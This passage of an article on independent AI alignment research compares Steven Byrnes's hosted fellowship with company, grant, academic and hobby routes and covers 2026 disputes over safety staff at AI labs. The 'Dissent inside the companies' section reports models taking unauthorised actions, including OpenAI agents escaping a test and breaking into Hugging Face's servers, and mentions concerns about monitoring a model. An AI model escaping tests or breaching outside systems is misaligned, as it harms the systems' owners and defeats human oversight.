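Seth Herd, the coworker who caught the mistake in Byrnes's 2025 draft, has faced the same choice. Astera supports his alignment work too, though he isn't one of its three listed Fellows. He spent 23 years in O'Reilly's laboratory, where he developed a theory of how a brain that does most things in parallel produces one thought after another. He decided not to publish it, to avoid hastening AGI. By 2026 he had changed his mind about the danger and outlined the theory, which is that neurons tire as they fire, letting the next related thought take over.

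Herd relaxed because he thought LLMs had eclipsed brain-like approaches. He puts the chance that the first AI able to take over the world will be an enhanced LLM at 50 to 90%. If he is right, discussing how brains think does little harm. Byrnes can't use this argument because he expects LLMs to fall short.

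## How does the position compare with a lab job, a grant, academia or a hobby?

In July 2022, a month before he joined Astera, Byrnes published *Changing the world through slack & hobbies*, a theory of why people so often do important new work before anyone pays them for it. He concedes that jobs provide time, money and colleagues, and that nobody makes integrated circuits in their spare time. But he argues that someone who needs work that is both important and immediately paid has to compromise on both. A hobby with almost no resources can then achieve more than a well-funded compromise, because it can focus on the right problem. He thinks the best outcome is for the hobby to grow into a job that rewards exactly what the person has decided to do, which requires them to know what that is first.

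Byrnes's main evidence comes from his own doctorate. He went into physics to invent better solar cells and chose a graduate school with an unusual amount of solar research. His first two labs did fashionable physics that, in his view, had no chance of making practical cells cheaper or better. He coauthored two papers there, which by 2022 had about 1,400 and 500 citations. A lab that did plausibly useful development work was a terrible match for his skills. He had also written code that simulates the optics of solar cells, which he cleaned up, documented and put online for free in his spare time. People in the research departments of at least two solar companies have used it. He believes he helped solar technology only through side projects like this one, which did almost nothing for his academic career.

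The comparison makes hobbies look a little better than they should. Nobody has measured the code's effect, and he could draw on years of training in those labs when he wrote it. Another of his free-time ideas led to a paper and a rejected patent application but had no practical result. Still, the example shows how little citations can have to do with what a researcher set out to do.

In the January 2026 revision of his series, Byrnes recommends finding a funder who also wants AGI to be safe. Government science money can pay for useful work too, but then the researcher has to impress people with other goals. He writes that he dramatically underestimated how bad this kind of compromise was, even though others had warned him. He thinks a boss, a thesis committee or the need for an impressive CV can do the same damage. He sorts his list of open problems so that people stuck with such a boss or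 committee can pick ones that look like ordinary neuroscience or computer science.

### When the hobby goes nowhere

A software engineer who commented on the essay had already tried alignment research as a hobby. While working at a startup, a job they found draining, they set a modest goal of analysing one paper and publishing a short article about it. They never published the article, even with regular advice from an alignment researcher. They had little time and even less energy for it, and had picked a paper that wasn't really about AI safety. They then planned to save money, resign and try full-time research for three months to a year. They still advised others to try the hobby first, since failing at research in the evenings doesn't mean you would be bad at it as a job.

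Another reader doubted that slack, meaning spare time, energy and freedom, explains much. In this reader's experience, the people who accomplished the most had small or moderate amounts of it and were good at choosing neglected questions. Byrnes partly agrees. He wasn't sure whether to include slack on his list of ingredients, because the blogger Scott Alexander did some of his best writing during a medical residency. He also says he doesn't know why some people with free evenings start ambitious projects and most don't.

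His experience suggests that attention matters more than hours for a hobby. His AGI safety hobby slowed down when he worked on lidar at Draper, a project he cared about and thought about in the shower. It sped up when he worked on military navigation, which he never felt much passion for. This is in some tension with his advice to find a pleasant, invigorating day job.

Someone who read a draft raised a harder problem, that side projects have no clear point of failure. A lack of success feels excusable because you never try all that hard. This reader knew of several people who had put huge effort into projects that were going nowhere, and suspected that they would have given up sooner if they had tried full-time. Byrnes replied, in effect, that people shouldn't do that. A hobbyist owes nobody anything and can switch projects at any time, and he had himself walked away from 15 years of expertise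 in physics. That is a good reason to feel free to stop, but it doesn't help anyone recognise when they should. With a one-year grant, people at least have to decide whether to continue when the money runs out.

### Five ways to do the work

Byrnes has done research as a doctoral student, a hobbyist, a grantee and a hosted fellow, though his doctorate had nothing to do with AI. He has never worked at an AI company. His present position looks like this beside the alternatives:

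| Route | Choice of topic | Security | Models and computing | Colleagues | Publishing and dissent | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fellow | Own agenda | Usually several years, from one patron | Public models | Few, mostly remote for Byrnes | Free so far, on the public evidence | Probably under $206,000 for Byrnes in 2024 |
| Company safety team | Within company priorities | Salaried, but dismissal can be abrupt | Best available, though uneven | Many | Company review and confidentiality rules | Highest |
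| Personal grant | Whatever the funder approved | Often a year | Public models | Few, unless a mentor helps | Free | $35,000 and $60,000 in two 2021 grants |
| Academia | Shaped by advisers and reviewers | Several years for a doctorate | Limited | Adviser and other students | Free but slow | Low for students |
| Unrelated job plus hobby | Anything | As safe as the day job | Public models | People online | Mostly free | Day-job salary |

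Computing power is the best reason to join a company. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and universities can't match that. Access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Lacking it limits Byrnes less than most researchers, because he studies reward functions for a kind of AI that nobody has built. His position would be much more limiting for someone who wanted to study how the newest LLMs behave.

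Companies also decide what their staff can publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for unflattering implications. Staff who expected trouble in review didn't start the work. The projects they do pursue are compromises in Byrnes's sense, because the topic has to matter and also get past the communications department. Academics are freer, but they have to satisfy reviewers, and even the fastest conferences take about three months. They also earn far less. The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

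Personal grants give more freedom than either, but for a short time. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021), from about when Byrnes got his own grant, describes a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi for a year of independent research. Effective altruists run the fund. Barnes had already supported Shimi with lottery money, so Shimi was moving from one short grant to the next. Adam Gleave, who assessed him for the fund, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. It helped that Shimi had a doctorate, got an hour a week of informal mentoring from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and wanted a permanent job at an organisation. Gleave was funding a step towards such a job, and Byrnes's grant turned out to lead to a job too.

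Posts like Byrnes's exist elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, working out what he thought about advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that he often meets people in AI who wish for the same time and space. His position was less independent than Byrnes's in one respect, because he joined, and later led, a team that examined the beliefs behind the foundation's spending, and the foundation needed the answers. He wrote most of his personal essays outside working hours. He then left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude, so even a researcher with this kind of freedom may give it up for a company job.

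### Dissent inside the companies

Staff at AI companies have a kind of influence that Byrnes lacks. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response. The letter's effect is hard to judge because both companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* attributes OpenAI's pause to that break-in.

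The Hugging Face investigation also led to a dispute about what happens to staff who work closely with outsiders. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

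Their accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they also denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest model.

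OpenAI said an investigation had found a pattern of violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no details. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If OpenAI's account is true, the three researchers broke rules that any company handling secrets would enforce. Even then, OpenAI both wrote the rules and investigated the breach, and the three said the way it had communicated the firings was making colleagues afraid to speak. Byrnes's patron could presumably also drop him without explanation, but Byrnes seems to hold few secrets that anyone could accuse him of mishandling.

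On 8 October, the day the three published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded staff to resign. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he concedes that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work still isn't slowing a dangerous race enough because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that it lacks time and "people like you".

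Hubinger, who by then led alignment science at Anthropic, had explained his position a month earlier, when his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed the company was trying its best. That is a weak argument for staying. Joe Benton, who worked under Hubinger before leaving for METR, gives a stronger one in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that his former colleagues fear less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but also fear taking part in enormous harm if they continue.

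Scott Alexander, who doesn't work at an AI company, makes the fuller case for working at one. In *Against SURA* (2026), he prefers a global pause but wants a backup plan in case nobody can arrange one. Under that plan, companies that take alignment seriously would get ahead of the others, then use their lead to do safety research just before they build superintelligence. They would need good alignment teams at that point, and they won't have them if everyone who cares has resigned. Alexander himself calls the plan dangerous. It depends on a company actually stopping to use its lead, and Benton thinks competition pushes every company to underinvest in safety.

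A company safety team would mostly want Byrnes to work on LLMs, which he expects to stall before AGI, so the job would be another compromise project. That makes the choice easier for him than for a researcher who expects LLMs to reach AGI, who has much more to lose by staying outside the companies.

### A field of about six people

Few funders will pay for work like his. By his 2026 figures, less than $1.5 million a year goes to all technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including taxes and overheads, that pays for fewer than six people. At the $60,000 that Shimi got in 2021, it would pay for almost 25, though not many of them could have living costs like Byrnes's.

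These numbers are rough and getting old. In October 2026, Bengio reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, more than Byrnes's figure of $150 million a year for the whole field. Some people might count part of LawZero's work as alignment research unrelated to LLMs.

Byrnes adds that people disagree wildly about the total. Some would count everything Anthropic spends, which he put at $5 billion a year and rising. Others would be outraged by that, because they think the companies are increasing the risk of disaster and only a few scattered researchers are making progress. He doesn't take a side. The choice of total doesn't affect the number of jobs like his. With Anthropic's $5 billion included, $1.5 million falls from 1% of the total to about 0.03%, but it still pays for six people.

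### Could someone else do it?

Byrnes advises people to make a plan in their free time and then apply for funding, though he was offered both his grant and his job after years of writing in public. The writing is the part that others can copy. It develops their ideas, and two years of posts can also make them known to people who are hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a random person from the internet.

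More people are now trying to become known in alignment research. Applications to MATS, a programme that matches new researchers in the field with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Some of those people will be better prepared than Byrnes was in 2019. Few of them are likely to study the hypothalamus, so a newcomer with his interests might still stand out, but would then be looking for one of about six jobs.

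The small size of the field also makes it riskier to depend on one patron. When Benton left Anthropic, METR was ready to hire him. If McCaleb lost interest, Byrnes would have a strong reputation but very few places to go, and someone less well known would probably have to change subject.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who tried this and failed. The examples in *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* are almost all successes, such as the two hedge fund employees whose charity club became GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. The comments are more mixed. Besides the software engineer who never finished the article, another had done alignment work for years alongside a full-time programming job and recommended the arrangement, but wasn't sure whether the work amounted to much. Byrnes himself says that it's a terrible plan in some ways. Someone who fails at it in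 the evenings at least still has a salary, which the engineer from the startup was about to give up.
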